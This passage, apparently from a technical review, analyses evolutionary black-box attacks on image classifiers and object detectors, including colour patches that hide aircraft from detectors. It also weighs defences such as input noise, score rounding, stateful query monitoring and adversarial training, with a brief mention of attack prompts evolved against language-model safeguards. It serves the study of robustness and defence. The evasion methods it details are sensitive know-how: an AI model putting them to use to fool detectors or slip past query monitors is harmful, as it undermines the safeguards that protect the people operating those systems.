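Removing unnecessary changes nearly eliminated NSGA-II's advantage over single-objective DE on this photograph. The paper's text gives reductions of 40% in changed pixels and 43% in total colour difference, but the table's figures for NSGA-II work out at about 88% for both. One photograph is weak evidence, but the clean-up also reduced the changes for every method across the larger set, where NSGA-II still ended with the fewest.

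A fast single-objective search followed by this clean-up seems better for most attackers. A fair test would compare the final perturbations from both approaches after the same total number of queries, including those used for the clean-up.

A perturbation that changes only a few pixels can still look unnatural. A few black dots on a pale background are easy to see, even if everyone still recognises the object. Bartlett and colleagues didn't test their images on people. Such a test would need to measure both whether viewers recognise the object and whether they notice the alteration.

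### Why one photograph is not enough

A physical attack puts the perturbation on a real object, for example as a sticker on a road sign. The attacker can't control the exact pixels that reach the model, because they depend on the printer, camera, lighting, distance and angle. Faint noise that differs from pixel to pixel rarely survives being printed and photographed.

If the search scores each candidate on one photograph, it may find a pattern that works only in that photograph. Suppose an attacker wants to hide a car from a detector. Sticker P gives the car a detection confidence of 0.05 from the front, 0.80 from the side and 0.65 in shade. Sticker Q gives 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. Judged from the front alone, P is better, but its average is 0.50 and Q's is 0.25. The fitness should therefore be an average over V views:

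fitness(z) = (1/V) × Σ f(view v of the object with sticker z).

Here f is the detector's confidence, which the attacker wants to lower. An attacker who needs the object to stay hidden throughout can minimize the highest confidence instead of the average, because one clear detection may reveal it.

Each view takes a separate query. A population of 60 over 100 generations needs about 6,000 queries with one view. Five angles, three distances and four kinds of light make 60 combinations, which raises the total to 360,000. Testing each candidate on ten random combinations takes 60,000 queries, but makes the fitness noisy. A poor sticker that happens to get easy views can then survive for many generations, particularly in DE, which doesn't normally score a surviving candidate again. Giving every candidate the same ten views makes the comparison fair, but the winner may work only in those ten.

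The attacker can usually simulate the views by rotating, resizing and brightening an image. This avoids photographing every candidate, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries, and the simulation may leave out effects such as glare or a curved surface.

### Why patches suit differential evolution

A plain coloured patch is easier to print than pixel noise and keeps its colour better in photographs. Like the translucent shapes used against image classifiers, it also takes few numbers to describe: two for position, three for colour and perhaps one for size.

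Unlike tokens, these numbers also suit DE's arithmetic, because moving a patch slightly or making it a little redder usually changes the detector's response only slightly. The scaled difference between two good candidates is therefore a sensible step.

*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses DE to hide aircraft from detectors in aerial and satellite images. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. The attack puts four plain square patches on each aircraft and succeeds if no box labelled as an aircraft overlaps the aircraft's true box enough to count as a match.

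Guo and colleagues identify two difficulties for DE. An image may contain several aircraft, and a single fitness score for the whole image doesn't show which ones a candidate has made harder to detect. More patches also mean more values to search, and letting every patch go anywhere on an aircraft wastes many queries.

### Saving the good part of a bad candidate

For each aircraft, ColorFD records the highest confidence of any matching box. The overall fitness is the sum of these values, and lower is better. Suppose an image contains three aircraft:

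| Candidate | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Child | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| Parent with the child's patches on aircraft 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Standard DE would discard the child because its sum is higher. ColorFD copies the child's patches for aircraft 1 into the parent, queries the detector again, and keeps the combination if the sum hasn't risen. Crossover should work well here because each aircraft's patches form a block that works mostly independently of the others.

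Each trial combination takes an extra query, so a child that loses overall but does well on five aircraft can require six queries instead of one. Guo and colleagues don't test ColorFD without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

### Finding the sensitive areas first

To narrow the search, ColorFD slides a coloured square across each aircraft, tries several colours at each position, and records how much the detector's confidence changes. It marks the area where confidence changes most, leaves the best colour there, and repeats the process to find the next area. DE then places its patches only in the marked areas. The sliding-square test resembles ZOO's gradient estimate, except that each change covers a whole patch instead of one pixel value.

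With 100 positions, eight colours and four regions, the probing would take 3,200 queries for a single aircraft. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried a version that needs fewer queries for twin-engine jets. They aligned 306 of these aircraft, combined their key regions into one map, and used it to guide three of the four patches on each aircraft. The sensitive areas were mostly on the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage.

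The tests used 100 images containing 407 aircraft. The table gives the percentage of aircraft that each detector missed.

| Attack | Needs gradients | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Noise | No | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Bbox-Att | No | 43.5% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| ColorFD, unguided | No | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| ColorFD, key regions | No | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |
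| AP-PA | Yes | 69.5% | 59.0% | 89.4% |
| BADEI | Yes | 77.2% | 77.6% | 94.8% |

Bbox-Att also uses DE, but it evolves the texture of a patch. Even without guidance, ColorFD hid far more aircraft than Bbox-Att, so plain patches and separate scores for each aircraft appear to help more than the key regions do. The noise baseline doesn't show how much evolution contributes, because it involves no search. Random patches with the same number of queries would be a better baseline.

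Key regions helped against the two YOLO detectors but not against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes possible object locations and then classifies them. Guo and colleagues suggest that the final confidence reflects too little of the first stage to guide the search. The shared map worked better against Faster R-CNN. The detector missed 99.3% of the twin-engine jets with the map, 97.4% without guidance and 87.9% with individual key regions.

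The shared map also needed far fewer queries than individual probing, not counting the queries used to build it. The researchers tested the map on the same 306 aircraft they had used to build it, so it may work less well on new ones.

### From image files to paper patches

For the physical test, Guo and colleagues stuck coloured paper patches to four metal model aircraft at the positions found by the digital search. YOLOv5u failed to detect all four, even though the colours had shifted slightly and the patches weren't perfectly placed. The true success rate could still be well below 100%, because an attack that works half the time would succeed on all four aircraft in about 6% of such tests.

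The camera also stayed in one place at one angle. ColorFD computes fitness from a single image of each scene, without averaging over views. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant change in viewpoint, scale or camera position can weaken the attack, and that the random search sometimes needs several runs to find good patches.

Averaging over views would make an already long search much longer. ColorFD runs for 100 generations with a population multiplier of 3. If each patch takes five numbers and the multiplier applies to the total count of numbers, as in the SciPy library, an image with four aircraft has 80 numbers and a population of 240. The search would then take about 24,000 queries with one view and 240,000 with ten, plus extra queries for combining candidates.

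The patches are also conspicuous. Guo and colleagues found that larger patches hid more aircraft, though the gains became small once the patch ratio passed 0.15. They leave making the patches harder to notice to future work. Penalising the contrast between patch and aircraft could help, but faint colours may be the first to disappear in a photograph.

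## Which defences work against an evolutionary search?

Most of the attacks so far targeted models that gave exact, repeatable answers to every query. A defender can blur those answers, refuse suspicious queries or retrain the model. Many earlier defences instead used gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial perturbations in place. According to an analysis that Alzantot and colleagues cite, seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on it. Gradient masking often doesn't stop a search that never uses gradients.

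### Defences that break only the gradient

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value before the classifier receives the image. Removing three of the eight bits leaves 32 levels, about 0.03 apart on the [0, 1] scale. If an attacker measures a slope as ZOO does, by raising and then lowering one value by 0.0001, both versions round to the same level more than 99% of the time, so the measured slope is zero. GenAttack makes much larger changes. If every value moves by a random amount of up to 0.05, about two thirds of the values reach a different level. The candidates then get different scores, and selection can work as usual.

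In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack against four defences: bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and ensemble adversarial training. Total variance minimisation drops half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Ensemble adversarial training trains a network on perturbations made for other models. The table includes the undefended results for comparison.

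| Dataset | Defence | Limit | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random reconstruction | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet | Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| ImageNet | JPEG | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |
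| ImageNet | Ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |

The JPEG and reconstruction tests used three times the usual limit of 0.05, which lets each pixel value change by up to 38 brightness levels instead of 13. GenAttack still needed more queries against JPEG than against the undefended models, so compression gives some protection. How often the attack would succeed against JPEG at the usual limit is unknown.

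ZOO succeeded on 8% of ImageNet images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG. It succeeded on 18% when the network had no defence, so the defences explain only part of its failure. Alzantot and colleagues go too far in claiming that gradient estimators in general can't be applied directly to such defences. An estimator like NES, which averages over larger random changes, can measure a slope across several rounding steps.

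Ensemble adversarial training was the leading defence against perturbations transferred from other models. GenAttack searches on the defended model itself, and the defence only doubled the median number of queries it needed. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack succeeded on every image, so the defence isn't a clear case of gradient masking.

### Why robustness tests include a search without gradients

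A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the gradient is useless. A gradient-free attack helps to tell these apart, which is one reason to include Square Attack in the AutoAttack collection. *Adversarial robustness assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2022) proposed a test that uses only black-box attacks, so it also works on classifiers without gradients. It considered differential evolution and CMA-ES as the optimisers. The attacks may change 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels freely, or change every value by up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 brightness levels.

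Kotyan and Vargas tested seven types of network and three defences, including adversarial training and random reconstruction, and found them all vulnerable at every level. They used a strict standard, counting a model as safe only if no attack on it succeeds.

A failed gradient-free attack doesn't prove robustness either. In an earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019), differential evolution fooled an undefended capsule network on 23% of images when every value could change by ten levels, while CMA-ES fooled it on 97%. With ten freely chosen pixels, differential evolution did better, succeeding on 57% against 41% for CMA-ES. A tester who ran only one of the two attacks could badly overestimate the network's robustness.

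### Noise that swaps the ranking

A defence that randomises the model's outputs interferes with selection. Suppose candidate A gives the target class a probability of 0.30 and candidate B gives it 0.34. The defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every reported probability. Querying each candidate once might return 0.35 for A and 0.31 for B, and the search would prefer A, the worse candidate. The difference between the two reported probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or 0.071, so this mistake happens in about 29% of such comparisons.

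The attacker can query each candidate M times and average the results, which divides the noise by √M. Nine queries per candidate reduce the share of mistakes to just under 5%. Halving the true gap from 0.04 to 0.02 would quadruple the number of queries needed for the same reliability, to 36 per candidate, and gaps tend to shrink as the candidates become more alike.

Elitism adds another problem, because the candidate with the highest reported score is often only the luckiest. If six candidates are equally good, the highest of their six reported scores is about 0.06 too high on average. A search that stores this score will reject later candidates that are truly better. Differential evolution has the same weakness. The attacker therefore has to keep rescoring survivors, which would be unnecessary if the scores were exact.

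To attack a classifier defended by random reconstruction, Alzantot and colleagues had GenAttack average 32 queries for each fitness value, so the median attack computed 5,888 values and took 188,416 queries. They counted an attack as successful only if the model chose the target class three times in a row. The defence is also slow for ordinary users, and it cut the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%, although retraining on reconstructed images can reduce that loss.

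### How much protection does input noise give?

A defence that takes less computation is to add faint Gaussian noise to each submitted image. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this against eight query-based attacks and concluded that even small noise neutralises most of them, with almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, thought this too optimistic because an attacker can take larger steps. When NES's sampling step and the defender's noise were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, increasing NES's step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

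Qin and colleagues prove a limit on how often noise can reverse a comparison. Let h be the true difference between two scores, ν the standard deviation of the noise, n the number of values in the image, and L the most that the score can change per unit of Euclidean distance. Then

P(wrong order) ≤ 2Lν√n / |h|.

The limit rises with the noise and falls as the gap between the candidates grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual error rate. A step that changes every value by 0.05 can alter the score by at most L × 0.05√n, so with ν = 0.02 the limit is never below 0.8. As the step shrinks, the limit soon exceeds 1.

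The linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01 better illustrates the effect of noise on a genetic algorithm. Noise of 0.02 on every input typically shifts the score by 0.02. One GenAttack mutation at its initial ImageNet settings, with a limit of 0.05, shifts it by about 0.008. The search would therefore misjudge a typical mutation about 39% of the time. A search that changes a whole tile or square at once can shift the score much more, so noise should disrupt it less.

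Qin and colleagues' results fit this. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and let the attacker choose the step size and average up to ten answers. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and success rates for untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.05, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet.

| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | NES | Square | Accuracy, ImageNet | NES | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
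| None | 96.6% | 99% | 98% | 74.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 95% | 88% | 73.0% | 76% | 90% |
| Noise of 0.05, after training on noisy images | 92.4% | 48% | 62% | 71.2% | 58% | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19% | 50% | 61.6% | 28% | 84% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 16% | 27% | 58.2% | 14% | 61% |

Noise of 0.02 barely slowed Square Attack, but it cut the success rate of SimBA, which makes small changes, from 72% to 39% on ImageNet. The stronger noise needs a classifier trained to tolerate it. Qin and colleagues didn't test a genetic algorithm or differential evolution. A search that mutates tiles would probably withstand the noise about as well as Square Attack, and one that mutates each value separately would do worse.

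Averaging repeated queries can also restore some of the attack success lost to noise, even when the repeats count towards the same query budget. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Square Attack failed on 30.1% of images with one query per comparison point, 16.2% with five and 12.1% with ten. But on ImageNet, averaging made NES slightly worse because it left fewer queries for steps.

### Rounding or withholding the scores

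Rounding the reported scores removes small differences in fitness rather than adding noise to them. In a targeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes, the target's probability may start at 0.0001 in one candidate and 0.001 in another. Rounded to two decimal places, both are 0.00. GenAttack normally makes the second candidate ten times as likely to become a parent, but rounding removes that difference, and its log-odds formula has to take the logarithm of zero. Differential evolution also stalls, because no child can beat its parent until one of them reaches 0.005.

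Rounding scores to two decimal places hinders a targeted attack most at the start. Once candidates score 0.30 and 0.34 for the target class, the search can still rank them after rounding. An untargeted attack has the same difficulty when the model is nearly certain of the true class, since 0.998 and 0.996 both round to 1.00.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* describes truncating the scores or adding noise to them as an easy defence against score-based attacks. Truncation does little harm to honest users, since few need a third decimal place. But the attacker can switch to a label-only search, which starts from an image that already has the wrong label. Withholding the scores altogether only forces the same switch, and it harms honest users more. A doctor, for example, would no longer know whether the classifier was 51%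 or 99% sure of a diagnosis. Publishing only the top class and its probability isn't enough to stop EvoBA, which uses nothing else.

Djilani and colleagues describe a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which alters the model's scores to send score-based attacks in the wrong direction while preserving accuracy. It does not change the labels that a label-only search relies on.

### Watching for near-copies

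An evolutionary search submits hundreds or thousands of versions of one image, which most ordinary users don't do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced defences that record earlier queries and check them for this pattern. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) sets out the usual parts: a store of past queries, a measure of similarity and a threshold. If a new query's similarity to a stored one exceeds the threshold, the service rejects the query or bans the account.

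Comparing whole images takes too long for a busy service. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, measured 23 minutes for comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others. They therefore reduce each image to a short fingerprint:

1. Round every pixel value to a multiple of 50 brightness levels, which removes most faint changes.
2. Slide a window along the list of values, 20 at a time for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, and convert the contents of each window into a number with a secret hash function. Identical contents always give the same number.
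3. Keep 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint, chosen by their size.
4. Flag the image if more than 25 of them match a stored fingerprint.

The one-pixel attack should be very easy to catch this way. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 windows, and changing one pixel affects at most 60 of them, so two candidates that alter different pixels differ in at most 4% of their windows. GenAttack's children also resemble their parents. At its CIFAR-10 settings, mutation changes one value in 20, usually by so little that rounding removes the change, so a child of a single parent shares about 88% of that parent's windows.

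Li and colleagues tested neither attack against Blacklight, but they tested five others, including NES, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged between 95% and 99.9% of each attack's queries. On CIFAR-10, it flagged at least 96% for four attacks and 69% for the Boundary Attack, which starts from a different photograph. It usually detected an attack within seven queries, but it needed 28 to detect the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 and 48 on ImageNet. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

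The 2019 detector flagged under 2% of attack queries in the same CIFAR-10 tests. It cleared its memory after each alarm, on the assumption that banning the account would end the attack. Attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. Blacklight compares queries from all accounts. Searching 100,000 fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and storing a million takes about 2 GB.

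### False alarms from ordinary cameras

Li and colleagues report false alarms on under 0.1% of benign images, but those images were unrelated pictures from test sets. A fixed camera also sends nearly identical images. In 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection* mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 stills from two video collections. The table gives averages over five attacks, with CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet second.

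| Detector | Attack queries flagged | Share of flagged queries that were benign |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% / 91% | 31% / 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned | 67% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. Retuning removed them, but then the detector missed a third to almost half of the attack queries.

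The two-phase detector first groups similar queries, then examines the model's scores for each group in the order the queries arrived. An attack builds each query on earlier answers, so its scores tend to drift, while the scores for a static scene should vary without a pattern. Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector applies a standard statistical test for dependence between the scores. On average, it identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

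The experiment in the table made this task easier by shuffling the stills, which removes any drift present in real video. A second experiment used consecutive stills and also produced no false alarms, although 100 sequences of 50 images can't cover every kind of camera. Someone walking slowly towards a lens could also cause drift. An evolutionary search should show a trend across generations, but none of the five attacks used a population.

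Attackers can respond by making their queries look less alike, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) considers detectors that compare individual queries vulnerable to this.

Monitoring also comes too late for the easiest images, because it takes at least two similar queries to trigger an alarm. Square Attack's starting stripes fooled an undefended VGG-16 on at least half of the images with a single query each. Monitoring also doesn't help once someone has a copy of the model and can search in private.

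### Training on perturbed images

Noise and monitoring make adversarial perturbations harder to find, whereas adversarial training tries to remove them. For each training image, the program looks for a perturbation within a set limit that raises the loss, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. If this leaves fewer successful perturbations within that limit, they are harder to find with any search method.

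In Djilani and colleagues' tests with a perturbation limit of 4/255, adversarial training reduced Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 79.0% to 16.1%. The rate was about 9% on the four larger networks, whose training also included extensive data augmentation and pretraining. Better training seems to have mattered more than size, since the rate hardly varied among these four even though the largest had more than twice as many parameters as the smallest.

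Adversarial training protects less well under conditions that differ from those used in training. Djilani and colleagues report that Square Attack reached a 79% success rate, apparently on the defended ResNet-50, when the perturbation limit was 16/255 and the number of queries was doubled. That figure is uncertain, because they also describe a different attack as the only one to exceed 30% in their analysis of larger limits. Alzantot and colleagues note that networks trained under an L-infinity limit have proved less robust to attacks that use other measures of size, so a network that resists faint noise may still be fooled by large changes to a few pixels.

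Few researchers have tried evolutionary attacks on such networks, and the two results already mentioned are far apart: 40.2% for full CMA-ES on CIFAR-10 and a doubtful 93.5% for QuEry Attack on ImageNet.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 89.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 61.6% on ImageNet. Newer networks are more accurate. Djilani and colleagues' figures imply that Swin-L, the strongest single model they tested, classifies roughly 80% of unaltered images correctly. But Swin-L has 197 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50, and needs far more elaborate training.

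### Evolved perturbations as training and test data

A defender could use an evolutionary search to produce the training perturbations, but using gradients takes far less computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so attacking each one once at GenAttack's median of 804 queries would take about 40 million evaluations, and the defender would have to repeat the attacks as the network changed. Ten gradient steps per image take 500,000 forward and backward passes, and the defender has the weights needed to compute the gradients.

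Evolution is more useful when the defender also lacks a convenient gradient, as with prompts or the design of a whole system. A 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues describes evolutionary searches over training data, network designs, training methods and the safeguards around a deployed model. In some of this work, attacks and defences evolve together. A language model's safeguards are changed in response to new attack prompts, and those changes affect which prompts succeed in the next round.

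Evolved perturbations can also serve as a fixed test. *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a search for network designs that resist attack. Running a full attack on every candidate would take too long, so the search counts how many stored perturbed images fool each one. These images were made earlier with differential evolution and CMA-ES, under L0 and L-infinity limits of several sizes. But perturbations transfer unreliably between models, so a design may score well simply because the images were made for a different network. Only a fresh attack on the finished model can rule that out.
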